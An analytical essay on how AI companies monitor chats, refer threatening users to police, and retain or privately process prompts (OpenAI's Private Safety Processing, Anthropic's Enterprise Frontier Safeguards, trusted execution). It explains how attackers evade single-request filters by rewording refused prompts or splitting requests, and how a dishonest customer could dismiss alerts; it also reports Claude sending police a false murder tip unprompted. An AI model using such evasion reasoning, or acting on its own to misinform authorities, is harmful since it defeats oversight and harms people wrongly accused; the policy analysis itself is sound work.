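OpenAI's later changes suggest that the old rule was narrow. The company made its criteria more flexible because a user may be close to violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

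OpenAI started revising its criteria several months before the letter, so probably before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention anyone rechecking accounts that reviewers had closed under the old criteria. A company that lowers its threshold could recheck recent bans. To do so, it would have to keep flagged conversations longer, but only those of people it had banned for violence.

It's unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Mother Jones (2026) reports that local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by the shooter. A report from OpenAI might or might not have persuaded them to act. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the company had had an opportunity to prevent the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki,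 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman that month for negligence, wrongful death, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. They allege that the company kept quiet to protect its reputation and its planned stock market listing, and that the design of its GPT-4o model, which OpenAI had once adjusted for being too flattering, played a part in the attack. They also say that OpenAI only deactivated one login rather than banning the shooter, and that she followed the company's own instructions to open another with a different email address. The complaint says the safeguards against this "did not exist", which contradicts O'Leary's letter, and OpenAI's internal records should show which account is right.

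### Threats against Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has been quicker to call the police, at least when users threaten Anthropic. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police records. According to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises the records, the company reported threats against its staff to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or with customer support. In all five, Anthropic gave the police identifying details such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its own security staff doubted the threat was credible.

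In August a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the man wrote on a Friday afternoon and that Anthropic contacted the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Anthropic banned his account and told the police he intended to kill its employees. But the employee who spoke to the police said he wasn't worried for his own safety and wanted the incident on record. The man told the Standard that he had been joking and was embarrassed. By 4 September police had not arrested or charged him.

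Anthropic also refused to show the police the man's messages, citing its own policy, according to Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing in The American Prospect. The refusal protected the rest of his conversation but left the police with a name and an accusation they couldn't check. If he really was joking, the messages might have helped him.

Other reports are just as hard to fit to a single standard. In July a user wrote that he would bomb Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon and told Claude to call 911. Claude gave him a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic reported him the next day, after the time he had named. Its analyst told police that he didn't consider the threat credible. In June a man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, told a support chatbot that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee found a history of violent crime and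 believed the threat, though Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man told the Standard that the company "did what it was supposed to do" and that he still uses Claude.

Any business that receives a bomb threat can call the police, and a threat typed into a prompt is little different from one sent by post. These users also had more reason to expect a reaction than someone talking about a third person, because they were writing to the company they were threatening. But Anthropic was both the alleged victim and the judge of how serious the threat was, so these cases are a poor test of how the company treats threats against strangers.

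### Arrests in Florida and Katzrin

A Florida case comes closer to that. According to the arrest report, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she was going to shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* that Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident.

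*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that court records confirm a felony charge filed against her on 30 September for a written threat, an offence that carries up to 15 years in prison. The account of what she wrote comes from investigators, and her explanation is also second-hand. Sheriff Carmine Marceno told a local television station that she said she uses AI like a "diary".

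That explanation could matter in court. Florida's statute covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A private notebook wouldn't normally qualify, but prosecutors can argue that a Claude conversation does, because Anthropic's employees could read it and did. Her lawyer can argue that she was writing to a machine and didn't expect a person to see it. If prosecutors win that argument, a provider's decision to have people review conversations could help make a private outburst a crime.

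In a case in Katzrin, a town in the Golan Heights, Israeli police allege that a 41-year-old man asked a chatbot how to deprive his wife of her freedom without bloodshed, and said he would otherwise use a firearm. He then allegedly asked it to delete the conversation. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife* reports that police seized a gun he legally owned, and that his wife testified he had directly threatened to murder her. Prosecutors indicted him on 29 November 2026 on two counts of making threats. The article includes no explanation from the man.

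This is the strongest of the cases because his wife's testimony doesn't depend on interpreting a chat. It's less clear who alerted the police. A ynet headline by Yair Kraus (2026) named ChatGPT when the arrest became public on 19 November. IsraelInfo's Russian-language report, *Katzrin Resident Discussed His Wife's Murder with ChatGPT and Was Arrested*, says police attributed the alert to an "international structure", which the site took to mean OpenAI. But Eran Hildesheim's Hebrew commentary for Zman Israel, *Your Chatbot Is Really the Regulator's Collaborator* (2026), cites the indictment, names Claude and treats the arrest as the result of a report by an AI company. The arrest probably did result from such a report, but the police haven't said publicly how the conversation reached them.

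A recent case in South Korea looks more like a false alarm. On 24 November a man in his forties threatened in a Claude conversation to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Unlike in San Francisco, Anthropic shared the messages. It sent them with his details to the FBI, which alerted the Korean police. Officers visited him on 2 December with a special operations unit on standby. They found no explosives and concluded that there was no real danger, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). He said he had been annoyed by Claude's answers and had cursed at it as a joke. The visit came eight days after the threat, which would have been too late to stop someone who meant it and acted quickly.

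### From a flag to a police report

A classifier, the kind of software Google used on a father's medical photographs, makes the first decision. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) states that its classifiers check text, images and audio in real time. Users can learn from this that scanning happens, but not how often the classifiers make mistakes or how dangerous a message must seem before someone reads it. OpenAI can reasonably keep the exact settings secret, like AT&T's methods for catching toll fraud, but an overall error rate would reveal much less.

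Then a person reviews what the software has flagged. OpenAI has said that it trains its reviewers and consults outside experts on violence. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's review of threats comes from the Florida arrest report, in which investigators wrote that the company looks for key phrases and potentially threatening content. Reviewers can read what a user wrote but usually can't visit her, talk to her family or check whether she owns a gun. Police can do all of that, which is an argument for referring some uncertain cases to them and for telling them plainly how uncertain the reviewers are.

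The last decision is whether to refer a user to the police, and Anthropic describes its standard in two different ways. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September, allows it to share data when it believes this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Its support page on government requests describes an exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. The privacy policy is much broader, since it includes property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. A user who read only the support page would think the company could report her in fewer situations than the policy allows.

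The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published *AI Accomplices?* by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno on 23 November 2026. According to Brinsa, the paper examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public about how they handle violent content. The title of related material by the pair, *The Illusion of AI Responsibility and Violent Content*, suggests a critical verdict. Studying public statements can reveal gaps in what companies disclose, but not whether their staff follow sensible unpublished rules.

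Brinsa reaches a similar conclusion about the police reports in San Francisco and Florida. He argues that users can learn from Anthropic's policies what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast, by what threshold, or what happens to flagged conversations it doesn't report. He doesn't think Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case.

Companies could fill some of these gaps without helping attackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes hackers the company caught using Claude, including suspected state-sponsored groups. Anthropic could publish similar anonymized descriptions of threats of violence, along with the number of users it reports each year and how many of those reports led police to a real danger. The work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" promised in O'Leary's letter could include such figures.

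The decision to report should also stay with people for now. Claude sent US police false information about an unsolved murder without any employee deciding to send it. In October 2026 the police criticised Anthropic, calling the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Euronews' *Claude AI sent US police a false murder tip, authorities say* (2026).

### Emergency disclosure

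The Stored Communications Act limits when providers can give users' communications to the American government, but it makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may share them if it believes in good faith that danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A matching exception covers account records such as names and billing addresses.

Both exceptions allow a provider to disclose but don't require it to. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* points out that federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material but not threats of violence, which left OpenAI to set its own reporting threshold in the Tumbler Ridge case. Some legislators want to replace this choice with a duty to report.

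The exception fits the Florida case fairly well, since the woman had allegedly named a target and said she had a gun. It fits the August report in San Francisco poorly, since Anthropic made that report after a long weekend and partly to have the incident on record. But the Act also lets a provider disclose information when necessary to protect its own rights or property. Anthropic might rely on that exception for threats against its offices, but OpenAI couldn't have used it to report a danger to a school.

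Neither exception would easily cover the security consultant's twenty questions, because they don't amount to an emergency and the mail server wouldn't belong to the provider. A company can't give itself an exception to a federal statute, so Anthropic would need her consent to report them, even though its privacy policy mentions serious harm to property and might seem to allow a report.

### Why most alarms are false

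Very few people are planning a serious attack, so even a good classifier will mostly flag people who aren't. For example, suppose a service has 500 million users (O'Leary refers to "hundreds of millions" of ChatGPT users). Suppose that in a given year 500 of them, or one in a million, are planning a serious attack and reveal something about it in their chats. Suppose also that the classifier flags 99% of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else.

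The chance that a flagged user is really an attacker is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of users who are attackers, *s* is the share of attackers the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of other users it flags by mistake. With these numbers the answer is about 0.1%. The classifier catches 495 of the 500 attackers, but it also flags about 500,000 other people.

Human reviewers can remove most of these false alarms. The table compares two rules for reviewers. Under the strict rule, they report 90% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the other flagged users. Under the looser rule, they report 99% and 5%.

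| Stage | Attackers | Other people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags them | 495 | 500,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Police hear about them under the strict rule | 446 | 5,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Police hear about them under the looser rule | 490 | 25,000 | About 1 in 52 |

The looser rule leads to reports on 44 more attackers and 20,000 more people who weren't going to attack anyone, or roughly 450 mistaken reports for each extra attacker. If police stopped one attack in four after a report, there would be about 1,800 mistaken reports for each additional attack prevented.

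These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If attackers were ten times as common, about one flagged user in 100 would be an attacker before any human review. In the original example, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless user in a million for half of the flagged users to be attackers. The formula also counts every flagged user who isn't planning an attack as a mistake, but some of those people will have made real threats or be in serious distress, and may need help.

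The ratio is not enough to set the threshold, because a mass shooting does far more harm than a mistaken phone call. If police responded to uncertain reports with a phone call or a quiet visit, 1,800 mistakes might be acceptable. If they sent armed officers each time, some visits could end in injury or death, and the case for the looser rule would be much weaker.

### Whether to report more people

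Eby and the Tumbler Ridge families believe OpenAI should have told the police, and Altman now agrees. Their best argument is that police can combine a company's warning with things the company doesn't know. Police in Tumbler Ridge already had other reasons for concern, so a chat that looked vague to OpenAI's reviewers might have looked more serious to them. Marceno, the Florida sheriff, argues more simply that police have to take it seriously when someone uses AI to make a threat.

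J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer in another suit against OpenAI, argues that suspending accounts isn't enough, because the company can restore them. According to Hoodline (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI deactivated a dangerous user's account in August 2025, that human reviewers then restored it, and that nobody warned the people he might hurt. Wade-Scott's client, who is suing as Doe, sent OpenAI a formal notice of abuse in November and copied in the police and the FBI. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged the notice but didn't follow up, and police arrested the user the following January on four felony charges, including assault with a deadly weapon and making a bomb threat.

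If those allegations are true, this decision was much easier than the one in the Tumbler Ridge case. Dangerous people are far more common among users whom a named person has reported than among all users, so false alarms are much less of a problem. A provider could reasonably set a lower threshold for reported users without lowering it for everyone else.

Boguslaw accuses Anthropic of taking a "pre-crime" approach by reporting people for what they say, without due process. He links this to the company's wider security work, which includes tracking protests near its executives. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it follows "concerning behavior over time" to catch escalation early. It is sensible to protect staff who have received death threats this way. But critics of the company may reasonably worry that angry words about AI will put them on the same list as someone with a rifle,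 and a lower threshold makes this more likely.

Another objection is that people will stop confiding in chatbots. Hildesheim writes that the most common mistake of 2026 is to treat a chat window as a priest or a personal diary. He sees a lot of logic in reporting threats but also a serious problem, because the friendly conversation hides the fact that the system reads what users write and may report them. Altman has argued that conversations with an AI should be legally privileged, like those with a doctor or lawyer. Altman also supports more reports, and the two positions are consistent only if the exceptions to confidentiality are narrow.

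Psychotherapists have argued for fifty years about whether to break confidentiality when a patient threatens someone. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and released him. He later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim. Justice William Clark dissented, warning that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and more people would get hurt.

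Clark's warning applies to chatbots if talking to one calms some people down or leads them to get help. O'Leary says OpenAI wants ChatGPT to de-escalate such conversations and direct users to local support, which it can't do for people who have stopped talking to it. But a chatbot isn't a trained therapist, and the Tumbler Ridge families allege that ChatGPT's design made matters worse. Without evidence on how often these conversations help, it's hard to know how much harm a provider would do by scaring people away.

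Companies can also respond without calling the police. When OpenAI's software and trained reviewers detect signs that a teenager may seriously harm themselves, the company may notify the parents. It says it shares only what the parents or emergency responders need to keep the teenager safe. Telling a relative would be riskier in a case like Katzrin, where the alleged target was a family member. For an adult who makes vague threats, a reviewer could first restrict the account and offer a crisis line, then watch for signs of a target or a weapon.

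Monitoring works only while the person keeps using the service. A frightened user may stop, and someone seriously planning an attack can switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no reviewer will see what they ask.

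## Business access to hosted models and the dispute over keeping logs

Many banks, hospitals and law firms won't buy access to a hosted model if the provider's staff might read their prompts. AI companies won some of these customers by promising to keep none of their prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew that promise for its most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI then spent much of the year looking for ways to check customers' prompts without keeping them.

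### Thirty days by default

Anthropic and OpenAI normally delete API prompts and responses within about 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows longer storage when the company needs it to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. OpenAI makes similar exceptions, and its abuse-monitoring logs can also include classifier results for a prompt.

Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps the content out of those logs. Customers must apply for it, and those OpenAI approves become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI also offers a weaker version called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps most content out of the abuse logs but still allows storage for features that need it.

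OpenAI still stores some data from accounts with zero data retention (ZDR). Some features don't work without storage, so a file that a customer uploads through OpenAI's file service stays there until someone deletes it. To avoid repeating work, OpenAI may also keep a model's intermediate calculations, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours on the machine that made them. It also keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse, because it has a legal duty to report them. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide for buyers from the consultancy Convective, adds that OpenAI's promise that its personnel can't review content doesn't cover automated systems, which still process every prompt.

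Zero data retention (ZDR) is valuable because nobody can steal or subpoena a log that doesn't exist. When the court in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, the company said the order didn't affect API customers with ZDR.

The cost is that the provider can't examine the security consultant's twenty questions together.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts and responses from its "Mythos-class" models for 30 days, including those from customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The first Mythos-class models were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. Customers with ZDR still had it for older models. People on consumer plans saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

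The rule also covered customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's equivalent, the logs stay with the cloud company. A Microsoft customer with zero data retention had to open a separate subscription to use the new models. Because Anthropic owned the weights, it could set conditions for storing data on other companies' machines.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons for keeping logs. Some attacks become visible only across many requests, and the company considered the new models capable enough to justify what it called a conservative approach. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after software has flagged something, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.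 Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

These are good protections against a curious employee, but they don't help a customer whose contracts forbid handing over the data, because the customer breaks those contracts as soon as Anthropic stores the prompt. Anthropic later acknowledged a version of this problem in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A company that lets another vendor hold its data has to notify all its customers and update its contracts.

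Some organisations refused the terms. Microsoft restricted use of Fable 5 inside the company, although its cloud business was selling access to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model. Those tests depend on puzzles that developers haven't seen, and a developer that stores them for a month could study them. Anthropic had promised not to train models on the data, but a test is less credible if it relies on a promise from the company being tested.

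Individual programmers objected too. In a thread on the forum Hacker News started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a user called pseudosavant pointed to Anthropic's statement that it would delete data after 30 days "in almost all cases". The user thought "almost" left the company free to keep what it liked. That was a fair reading of a loose phrase, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* now describes 30 days as a minimum. The same user noted that when a coding agent uses the model, "all traffic" is basically a company's entire codebase. An agent opens files by itself, so the logs include material that no employee decided to send.

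### What a single request leaves out

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's Chinese-language report *OpenAI Adds AI Safety Layer* (2026), says a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. Anthropic's examples differ in how much information the system would have to retain.

One is repeated rewording. A model that refuses a dangerous request may accept the same request in slightly different words, so an attacker can send hundreds of versions and wait. If each version has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *N* versions does is

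1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

An attacker whose attempts each have a 0.5% chance of success has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. A filter that examines one request at a time is weakest against this kind of attack, because the successful request is one it classified as acceptable. The 499 refusals would expose the attacker, but only if the software keeps a record of them.

Another risk is that someone steals a firm's API key. The key is a string of characters, so a thief who copies it can send requests in the firm's name. These requests may look unremarkable one by one, but they stand out when they come from a new place at an odd hour, or when a dental insurer's key is suddenly used to ask about computer viruses.

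The last is an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together might reveal an attempted cyberattack. The attacker can spread the pieces over several weeks or accounts.

Only the split attack, in which someone spreads a harmful request across many different questions, is a strong reason to store the text of prompts for weeks. Metadata would expose many people who use stolen API keys. To catch users who reword refused prompts, a provider could keep short-lived fingerprints of those prompts and count the near-duplicates. But someone who asks twenty different questions over two weeks leaves no near-duplicates, so software has to compare what the questions were about.

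The consultant's requests show how far that comparison can go. Suppose one user in 100,000 is preparing a break-in, and each of her questions is 1.3 times as likely to come from such a person as from an ordinary programmer. If each question counts as independent evidence, then after *n* questions

odds of an attacker = starting odds × 1.3^*n*

One question hardly changes the odds of misuse, while twenty multiply them by about 190, to roughly 1 in 530. That might justify a closer look, but closing an account on those odds would be absurd.

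A longer log wouldn't settle the matter, because a consultant with a contract asks much the same questions as a burglar, in much the same order. When the software compares those two groups, the factor by which each question multiplies the odds falls from 1.3 to about 1, so even twenty questions leave the odds roughly unchanged.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI replied on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing (PSP). The company noted that customers had been able to use some recent models only if they let the provider keep sensitive content, and it promised to continue offering zero data retention (ZDR). It didn't name Anthropic, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) did. PSP is for eligible API and enterprise customers. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused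 Alternative* notes that it doesn't extend to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans.

OpenAI has since published a white paper and a guide for customers. As Convective summarises the guide, the process works like this:

1. A classifier checks each prompt and response. If it refers the exchange for further checking, or if a sampling rule happens to pick it, the system encrypts the exchange.
2. The system writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where it expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete records sooner.
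3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record, but no copy.
4. Automated software examines related records together.
5. If it finds a problem, OpenAI learns the category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate with its own data.

A customer can add its own encryption key, in which case OpenAI's key alone can't open the records.

A customer with "zero" retention therefore still has a 30-day record, in an account it controls. Gogia says that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He adds that someone still has to investigate, and that this is now the customer's job.

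PSP stores less than Anthropic's rule does, which is good for privacy and bad for finding split attacks. None of the consultant's questions is alarming by itself, so the classifier may not refer any of them. That leaves the sampling. If the system samples each exchange with probability *r*, the chance that it stores at least two of her twenty, the minimum for any comparison, is

1 − (1 − *r*)^20 − 20*r*(1 − *r*)^19

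If it sampled one exchange in 100, the chance would be about 1.7%. If it sampled one in ten, the chance would be about 61%, but the customer would be storing a tenth of everything its staff typed. A classifier that refers mildly suspicious questions would do better than random sampling, but it would also require storing more.

Suppose OpenAI learns from a thin alert only that the consultant's employer has a severe problem in the cybersecurity category. It can restrict the account, but it can't tell a hired tester from an attacker because its employees can't read the prompts. The employer can appeal by sharing them, which may work well for a security firm with a signed contract. But the firm may also have to choose between losing the tool and showing its client's weaknesses to an outside company.

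OpenAI can also move closer to Anthropic's approach, because it reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, with advance written notice. Under an option called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content on its own infrastructure, and nobody reads it unless the law requires it. OpenAI may impose Safety Retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

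The two companies' policies were therefore more similar than the August announcement suggested. Anthropic required storage for everyone who used a class of models, while OpenAI can require it for customers it selects. OpenAI's approach is easier to defend as proportionate, as long as customers can find out why OpenAI chose them. The advance notice is fair to innocent customers, but it also gives customers who are misusing the models time to move their work elsewhere.

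### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the eight spent months working out who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data.

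Under EFS, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

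Anthropic had found that many customers wanted a person to check alerts but needed it to be one of their own staff. A law firm's files may be legally privileged, and a drug company restricts who sees its safety reports, but their staff already have permission to read this material.

Customer review would also suit the consultant. A reviewer at Anthropic would lack context, as did the Google employees who checked the father's medical photographs. A reviewer at her own firm can open the client's contract and clear her in five minutes. EFS is also more likely than PSP to connect her questions, if "a rolling window of traffic" means all traffic rather than a sample.

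Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so an employee can't tell from the label "EFS" which protections her company has switched on.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests asking any AI service where and for how long it stores data, and what it does with that data. For monitoring, it also matters who can act on an alert.

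| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's PSP with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content? | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some services | The customer | The customer, if it chooses to |
| Who holds the keys? | Anthropic, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer can add a key that OpenAI needs | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What software reads it? | Anthropic's classifiers, across all requests | OpenAI's classifiers, then a check across stored exchanges | Anthropic's monitoring, across a rolling window |
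| Who receives an alert? | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who reviews it? | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares the content | The customer, under fully automated review |
| Who can cut off access? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What exceptions remain? | Longer storage for flagged data or legal duties | Suspected abuse images; customers OpenAI moves to its own storage | Legal duties such as reporting abuse images |

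### Rollout by December 2026

OpenAI began a phased rollout of PSP to API customers on 22 September, and its documentation now lists PSP among the standard data controls. Anthropic had hoped to make EFS broadly available in the autumn, but in late November its list of covered models still described a phased rollout.

In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ordinary zero data retention for their own internal applications. The offer excludes Mythos models. Anthropic still screens these customers' requests as they arrive and can withdraw the arrangement, but it doesn't keep the records it called necessary in June. It may consider banks and insurers unlikely attackers, which is reasonable, or it may have needed their business. The exception weakens the argument that everyone's prompts had to be kept. Other business customers remain under the 30-day rule.

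### Machines that their operators can't read

PSP and EFS deal with what happens to a prompt after the model has answered it. While the model is processing the prompt, whoever runs the machine can normally still read it.

A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent that. It is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. The chip encrypts the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Inside the protected area, the model processes the prompt as ordinary text, so it runs at close to normal speed, which it wouldn't do with homomorphic encryption.

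A customer also needs evidence that a distant server really works this way. Remote attestation provides it in four steps:

1. When the protected area starts up, the chip calculates a hash of the software in it, called a measurement. Changing one line of code changes the measurement.
2. The chip signs the measurement, together with a new public encryption key, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
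3. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the protected area that created the key can decrypt it.

If the operator adds code that copies prompts, the measurement no longer matches and the device refuses to send anything.

Attestation shows which program is running, but somebody still has to inspect the program to find out whether it is harmless. Apple addressed this in Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for its production servers so that outside researchers can examine it, and records each version in a public log. An iPhone sends requests only to servers whose measurements are in the log. The servers discard each request after answering it, and Apple's staff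 cannot log in to them. Another company relays the requests so that Apple doesn't see the user's internet address.

Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing, both from 2025, use similar methods. WhatsApp needed them to let AI summarise encrypted messages that its parent company, Meta, can't read.

OpenAI is now trying this with its own models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that Altman announced a pilot on 25 November in which prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them. Private Inference is still in alpha, with a small group of customers and no published price, according to Phoenix's Chinese-language report *OpenAI Tests Private Inference* (2026).

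Ownership still matters when a model runs in a trusted execution environment, because whoever has the machine can open it. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on traffic between processor and memory, extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, and forge attestations. Trusted execution environments offer good protection against a nosy administrator or a remote hacker but are weaker against a host determined to cheat its customers, who still have to trust the host's physical security and motives.

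### Misuse checks inside a sealed machine

A program inside a sealed machine can read prompts that the machine's operator can't. The model can still refuse a dangerous request, and a classifier running beside it can block the answer or send out an alert that contains only a category and a severity.

Such an alert reveals very little. With ten categories and three levels of severity, there are 30 possible alerts, so each carries less than five bits of information, about as much as one letter of the alphabet. But the provider decides what the categories mean. If it could secretly replace the test for cyberattacks with one for prompts that mention a merger, one bit would be enough to reveal a client's secret. The classifier therefore has to be part of the measured software, and customers need to know when it changes.

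Publishing the classifier in full would let attackers practise against it, as outsiders did with Apple's NeuralHash. An auditor could instead inspect it privately and vouch for its measurement.

Looking for misuse across sessions is harder. Apple's service couldn't connect the consultant's twenty questions, because it keeps no record of them and is designed not to identify the sender. A different design could save an encrypted history that only the approved software can open. The software would then read her history for the whole fortnight and release only an alert, if there was one. That would give the provider most of what it wanted from the 30-day rule without letting its employees read the history.

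In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that this kind of infrastructure can improve safety and privacy together. Tetali also lists problems that remain, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals are difficult because nobody at the provider can read what the software flagged. The consultant's firm would have to send its own copy of her prompts, and the provider would need to know that the firm hadn't edited it. One solution is for the machine to sign a hash of each exchange when it happens, so that anyone can later check the copy against it.

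### When the customer is the attacker

Customer review works when the customer wants to catch the culprit. A bank whose API key has been stolen welcomes an alert, and it can cancel the key faster than Anthropic could work out what was wrong. A firm whose employee is using its account for fraud will usually want to know too, though it may prefer to dismiss the employee without telling anyone.

A business has a weaker incentive to investigate misuse when the suspect is a paying user of its own product. Suppose a software company uses a hosted model in its help chat, and a user starts asking for working attack code. The company has to decide whether to investigate someone who brings in revenue, when the harm would fall on strangers.

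Customer review fails when the organisation itself is the attacker. If an intelligence unit like Unit 8200 used a hosted model for mass surveillance and the provider's software detected it, an alert to the customer would go to the people running the surveillance. A criminal group could set up a company, obtain the same terms as a bank and dismiss any alerts about its own activity.

As the companies describe them, PSP handles this case better than EFS. OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert and can act on them. Anthropic announced that flags go to the customer and didn't mention receiving a copy. Its real-time classifiers could still block individual requests, but they miss split attacks, which the stored logs were meant to catch.

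A dishonest customer might also delete records that it is supposed to keep. OpenAI's index should help detect this, since it would still list the deleted records. But OpenAI would not know what those records contained.

Providers can refuse private terms to customers they know little about, and both companies limit these arrangements to organisations they consider eligible. That would probably stop a shell company founded last month, but it wouldn't stop a government agency or an established firm that decides to break the law.

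For the most serious alerts, the provider should at least learn that an alert exists, and the customer should have to explain it within a fixed time. A security firm will set off many cybersecurity alerts for legitimate reasons, so the number of alerts means little unless the provider compares it with those of similar firms. If the explanation is poor, somebody other than the customer needs to read the prompts. OpenAI could use Safety Retention for this, but a hospital or law firm may have a legal duty to refuse. An independent reviewer, bound by the same confidentiality rules as the customer's own staff, could read the flagged exchanges and tell the provider only whether they support the customer's explanation.

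## Open-weight models on rented servers

A firm that objects to Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms can instead run an open-weight model on rented servers. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, is one current choice. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, write that the company released it in stages because of the risk of misuse, first to vetted security partners for testing, then to a wider group through an API, and finally as published weights. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could decide who used the model and monitor requests to its API. Now anyone can run a copy on a rented server, possibly without Z.AI ever knowing.

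### Two ways to rent

Suppose the security consultant wants to ask GLM-5.3 her twenty questions about software flaws. She could use an inference service, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and usually charges by the amount of text. Like a chatbot provider, the service can read everything she types. It can also put a filter in front of the model. If the filter misses something, the service can fix the filter for all its customers at once.

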